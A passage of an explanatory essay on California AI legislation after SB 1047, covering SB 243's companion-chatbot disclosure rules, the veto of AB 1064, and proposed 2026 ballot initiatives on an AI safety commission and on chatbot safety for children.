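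So the warning was wrong about the next laws on advanced models, which were lighter than SB 1047 and still aimed at the largest developers. Use-based rules did arrive, but they didn't replace these laws. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 243, which requires disclosures and warnings from companion chatbots, and vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on the same subject. Concern about children drove both bills and would have existed whatever happened to SB 1047.

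One proposed 2026 ballot initiative would have created a seven-member state commission to regulate large AI companies and required those companies to plan for displaced workers, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. Supporters of AB 1064, which Newsom had vetoed, filed another. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* explained that their measure reused much of the bill's language but added outright bans on some chatbot behaviour, compulsory safety audits and a right for injured children to sue. Mowshowitz had begged SB 1047's supporters not to take this approach.
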